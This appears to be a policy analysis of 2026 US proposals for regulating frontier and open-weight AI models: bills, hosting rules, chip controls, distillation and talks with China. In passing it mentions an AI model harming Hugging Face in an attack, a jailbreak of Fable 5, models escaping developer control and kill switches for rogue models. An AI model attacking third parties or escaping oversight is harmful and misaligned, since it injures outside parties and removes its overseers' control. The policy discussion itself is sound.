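Both protections proved weaker than Lambert had assumed. GLM-5.3 arrived less than five months after the Mythos announcement, and by his own price estimate it needs roughly a tenth to a sixth of the chips he had imagined. Yet in early autumn he became more confident. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold and its weights had been public for over a month, but little seemed to have changed. He argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks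 but no sudden leap in danger.

After Black October and the Binance theft, Lambert wrote in a post on 30 October that he still largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, at great expense. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe. The rapid rise in disclosures and reported hacks had changed his mind about how hard the adjustment would be.

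It had not persuaded him that open-weight models would cause a disaster. He pointed out that the damage had so far fallen mainly on companies that run large digital products, and that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit the malicious page. He still saw open models as helping to balance attackers and defenders, and expected people to cope, if imperfectly.

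Lambert's October argument relied partly on his prediction that Mythos-level open models would not cripple digital infrastructure. He made it before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and before the NCSC and the FBI issued their warnings. The attacks the agencies describe are serious, but they are closer to the faster and more frequent attacks he predicted than to the "actual disaster" that the podcast host Rob Wiblin warned of in April if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states.

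## Could proposed rules reach open-weight models released abroad?

Several proposals in Congress would let US officials block the release of a dangerous model, but they could not directly stop a developer in Beijing from posting a model's weights. The United States can restrict what American companies do with those weights. It can also make the next model harder to build by controlling chips and acting against distillation. Stopping a Chinese developer from publishing would require action by China's government.

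### What Congress is considering

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three detailed bills on frontier models that members of Congress had written by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and what a developer must do before release.

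The FRONTIER Act is Representative Lori Trahan's revision of a bill that she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It would rely on independent organisations to check models and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would also rely on independent organisations, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

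Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff or customers could use them, and it would require the models to meet federal standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

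Senate negotiators have discussed a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a "duty of care", requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not published a text. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts who would verify and test their models. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the aim was to deal with catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. A bill with that scope might not cover hacking, the risk that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos.

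Anthropic has written its own proposal, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

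In the table, the column on open weights applies each proposal's general rules to a developer that wants to publish a model.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who may block a release | Effect on open weights | State laws | Status and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The federal government | Officials could block publication, but would have no binding federal standard to apply | Stronger ones survive | Revision of a July bill |
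| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary | Tests would come before publication | Stronger ones survive | Draft text of 2 December. Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government, by refusing approval | The developer would need approval to publish | Stronger ones survive | Introduced 3 December |
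| Senate negotiators' draft | In dispute | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | Officials could block some models before publication | Overridden | No published text |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The government, if it shows a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Officials would have to prove imminent danger before publication | Some overridden | Anthropic plans to revise it |

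None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The Senate talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator Mark Warner's bill to give the government 45 days' access to models also failed to pass the Senate that month. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three detailed bills with sponsors from both parties, and only one of its sponsors is a Republican. Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in a Congress under Democratic control. They would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

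The SAFE AI Act's long delay before taking effect is a serious weakness. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures would take effect in July 2028. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, they would by then match closed models released around the start of 2028.

People also disagree about who should do the testing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, argued that rules fixed in law cannot keep up with AI and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would work better. Private evaluators might also be easier to hire quickly, given the doubts about whether CAISI has enough staff. But evaluators who depend on a few AI companies for their income may hesitate to give them bad news, even if no single payment depends on the result. Government evaluators avoid that conflict of interest, though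 they are vulnerable to political pressure.

### Should federal law override state law?

Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the clause focused on laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fit that description.

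Supporters of overriding state laws want to spare developers from following different rules in every state. Obernolte made this argument in his summary of the July bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A developer trains one model for the whole country, so one strict or badly written state law could affect users everywhere.

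Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws so broadly.

None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Representative Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, also wanted to leave Utah and other states room for their own safeguards.

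The patchwork of state laws is so far a weak reason for a federal override, because New York copied most of California's law and uses the same thresholds. The reason would be stronger if states set conflicting conditions for releasing a model. Since neither state can block a release today, an override would remove little direct protection at first, but it would stop states from adding that protection if the federal system proved weak.

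### An American closed model like Mythos

If the SAFE AI Act had been fully in force in early 2026, government evaluators would have tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic's staff began using it on 24 February. If the model had failed federal standards, the Commerce Secretary could have kept it from the Glasswing partners in April. Anthropic restricted the model anyway, so the law would have made more difference with a less careful company. It might also have helped against OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July, which involved a model that only OpenAI's staff were using.

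The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have sued OpenAI under such a rule. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is a different case, because the model is doing what its user wants.

Under the MONITOR Act, Anthropic would have needed approval to release Fable 5 in June. The company might well have received it, since US officials had already seen the model and helped test its safeguards. The government learned of the jailbreak that alarmed it only after the release, so a licensing system also needs a way to deal with problems that appear later.

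The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders could do this for a closed model. Jacobs said they were for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Amazon researchers' jailbreak, which revealed only minor flaws, might not have met that standard. If it didn't, Fable 5 would have stayed online unless officials found stronger evidence or used export controls again.

Under FRONTIER, an independent organisation would have evaluated the models and the government could have blocked them. But without binding federal safety standards, Anthropic would have had more trouble predicting what officials would accept.

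Anthropic's draft would set the highest bar for the government. Officials would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Officials could hardly have shown such a risk for Mythos Preview while a small group of partners was using it to repair software, or for Fable 5 based on the public evidence about the jailbreak.

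*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic told AFP that its proposal would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). After safety advocates criticized the draft, the company said it would rewrite the part on state laws because the wording was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

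Anthropic understandably wants a court involved, since it lost two products for more than two weeks under the June order without a hearing. But a requirement of imminent danger suits only closed models, which a company can turn off when the danger becomes clear. With open weights, officials have to act before publication, when the harm may still be months away and depend on what other people do with the files.

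### A Chinese open-weight model like Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. On 8 December, AISI reported that the model matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. That evidence might justify a block, but by then anyone could already download the model.

The SAFE AI Act would not have changed that. The US government cannot place evaluators in Moonshot's offices without the company's and China's cooperation. The Commerce Secretary could declare the release unlawful in the United States, but Moonshot could still post the weights from Beijing. MONITOR's approval requirement would have the same problem. Moonshot might apply for approval if it wanted American business customers badly enough, but a company that only posts files would lose little by not applying. FRONTIER's independent evaluators could examine the weights once they were public, but AISI can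 already do that without a new law.

The proposals could reach American developers of open-weight models much more easily. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Some senior Republicans support the idea, including Brett Guthrie, the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

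Unless the law made an exception, an American company could not publish a covered model's weights and still comply with the requirement, while Moonshot could ignore it. Testing and approval rules would put American open-weight developers at a smaller disadvantage, because they could still publish models that passed.

### Restricting hosting and commercial use

The United States could regulate the American companies that handle foreign weights, including hosting sites, cloud providers and businesses that build products on the models. In July 2026, reports that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models led to a public dispute, according to PPC Land. A broader bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would forbid imports of AI technology developed or produced in China, according to a legislative tracker from the law firm Steptoe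 (2026).

Such a ban would affect American businesses much more than criminals. A bank would stop using Kimi K3.1 Pro if the law required it, but an extortion gang would download the model from a foreign site. The Next Web writes that restrictions in general take a capability away only from "the people who follow the rules". Some of those people are defenders, such as Hugging Face, which used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 during the July attack.

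A commercial ban would still reduce the money and publicity that Chinese developers get from the American market. A ban that applied only to models above a stated level of danger would give them a reason to hold back their most dangerous weights. A ban on all Chinese models would not, because developers would lose the market whatever they published.

Rules for cloud providers might do more to hinder attackers. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs at least 35 high-end chips, so most criminals who want a private copy will have to rent computers. The rules could require American providers to check the identity of customers who rent that many chips and to investigate signs of an attack. Criminals could move to foreign providers or use stolen accounts, but that would take time and money. Honest users would still have access to the model. The rules would become less useful as smaller models improved.

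### Chip controls and action against distillation

Export controls on chips affect a foreign developer before it has a dangerous model to publish. The formula used earlier for independent training implies that a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power catches up in about 8.5 months. If controls halved that share to a twentieth, catching up would take about 11 months, giving defenders roughly ten more weeks. The controls would not affect weights that are already public.

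These gains depend on enforcement. In early December, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it, according to Hashim and colleagues.

Chip controls may also encourage Chinese companies to publish weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. A developer with plenty of chips would have more reason to keep its best model closed and charge for access. The controls could therefore slow the development of dangerous models but make companies more likely to publish the ones they finish.

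The US government has also begun to act against distillation. In April it announced that it would work with AI companies to detect it, build technical defences and develop ways to punish it, according to the newsletter The Framework (2026). By July it had considered sanctions on Chinese developers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The scale of distillation can be large. Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Alibaba's AI laboratory had collected 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in 44 days, about 650,000 a day.

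If distillation saves a rival two thirds of the computing power, stopping it completely could lengthen the calculated lag by at most about four months. The added delay would probably be shorter for hacking, because filters already block most advanced attack requests. Sanctions would also not cover a dangerous model whose developer had not copied anyone.

Even companies that oppose restrictions on open weights favour targeted legal and commercial measures against illicit distillation, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the industry's complaint about distillation awkward, because AI companies have faced lawsuits over training on allegedly pirated books. But that does not weaken the security argument for making distillation harder.

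### Keeping dangerous skills out of the weights

A developer can also try to make a model that is safe to publish, for instance by removing dangerous material from its training data. Unlike any restriction on users, this protection stays with the model wherever it is used.

The method is more promising for biology than for hacking, because a coding model that knew nothing about security flaws would write worse software. Developers might be able to leave out training on the hardest exploits, but someone with the weights and enough computing power could add that training later.

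Even where the method works, a foreign developer has to choose to use it. A US law could encourage this, for example by letting American companies host and use foreign models only if tests show they lack dangerous biological skills. Testers could check the published weights without the developer's help, including by retraining a copy to see how easily the skills return. The test would come after publication, but a developer that wanted American customers would have a reason to prepare for it.

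### An agreement with China

China's government can act before a Chinese developer publishes a model, while American rules on hosting or use can apply only afterwards. Under China's draft export rules, open releases would normally get a licence automatically, but officials could withhold it to stop a dangerous release.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not announced a limit on open releases. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. If officials also used that channel to discuss models, they could warn each other before a risky release.

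Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's written account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. None of the written statements released after the talks included that promise, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. None of these commitments sets a test for dangerous models or a rule for publishing weights.

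An agreement on open weights would be easier to check than one on secret research, because everyone can see when a company posts a model. But the weights could not be recalled after a violation was discovered, so the agreement would have to require testing before publication. Each government would need to trust the other's results or accept an outside tester.

A ban on publishing dangerous weights would also require China to give up more than the United States, whose best models are mostly closed. China would probably want something in return, perhaps easier access to chips. That access could speed up development of the Chinese models that worry Washington.

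A smaller step would be an agreed waiting period, like the two weeks Z.ai waited before releasing GLM-5.3's weights. The two governments could ask their developers to wait longer than that for any model above a shared threshold, and to give defenders in both countries early access. Companies could still publish, and hospitals and software makers would have time to prepare. China has its own interest in this, since its commerce ministry has said AI tools for creating malicious code could threaten Chinese infrastructure. Developers in other countries could still publish without waiting unless their governments joined.

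### Should governments restrict open weights at all?

The debate intensified in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Nvidia organised an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, and Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. The signatories warned that such rules could "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). OpenAI and Google joined within days, and the number of signatories reached 77, but Anthropic did not sign.

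One argument for open weights is competition, since a few companies that controlled the best models could raise prices, refuse customers and decide which uses were acceptable. Open weights also let users keep their data private and let researchers study how a model works. According to Wallstreetcn, the signatories also argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be hacked or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see.

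Supporters of open weights can cite two events from 2026. The June order cut off Anthropic's customers within hours, but it could not have disabled a model they already had on their own machines. The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies used closed models.

Supporters also worry that American restrictions would benefit Chinese developers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says that Chinese developers are already the world's default source of open-weight models, and proposes a safe harbor for American developers, which would give legal protection to those that meet set conditions. If US law discouraged American companies from releasing open-weight models, users abroad would probably choose Chinese models over expensive closed ones.

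The signatories have commercial interests too. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, points out that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. They included chipmakers, server vendors and cloud companies, which earn more when more organisations run their own models. But Anthropic has the opposite commercial interest, so looking at motives doesn't show which side is right.

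Some critics object to open weights for reasons beyond misuse. Although OpenAI signed the letter, Dean Ball, now its head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which Ball called "a dystopian hellscape".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, along with chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. Under this approach, developers could publish most models freely but would have to withhold any that proved too dangerous.

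Amodei's best argument is that in biology, defenders may gain less from open release than attackers, contrary to what its supporters expect. Anthropic warns that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using materials that are easy to get, while a defence could take years. A software company can send out a patch within days of finding a flaw, but people can't be protected from a new virus that quickly, so giving defenders the same model may not offset the attackers' advantage. Amodei thinks such questions should be settled by careful testing before a release, instead of a general assumption that openness is safe.

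Masnick (2026) is unconvinced, and accuses Anthropic in a headline of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". The objection has some basis. A closed model with dangerous skills can pass a safety test if its filters work, as Fable 5 did, but an open-weight model with the same skills would fail because users can remove the filters. Applying the same threshold to both would therefore ban open release above a certain level of ability.

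Supporters of a threshold can reply that the different treatment reflects a real difference in control. The important question is then where to set the threshold. Mishcon de Reya supports a capability threshold with an exemption for smaller developers, but says AI companies should not set the threshold alone. A capable model from a small company is as dangerous as one from a large company, so the exemption should spare small developers paperwork without letting them publish a model that has failed a test.

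Events in 2026 support a high threshold for hacking. Open-weight models close to Mythos have been public since August, and attacks have become faster and more frequent. But the UK's NCSC thought ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. The case for a strict threshold is stronger for biological weapons, where one success could kill many people and defenders might have no quick remedy. In either case, a threshold that only the United States enforced would apply to Meta and Nvidia but not to Moonshot.
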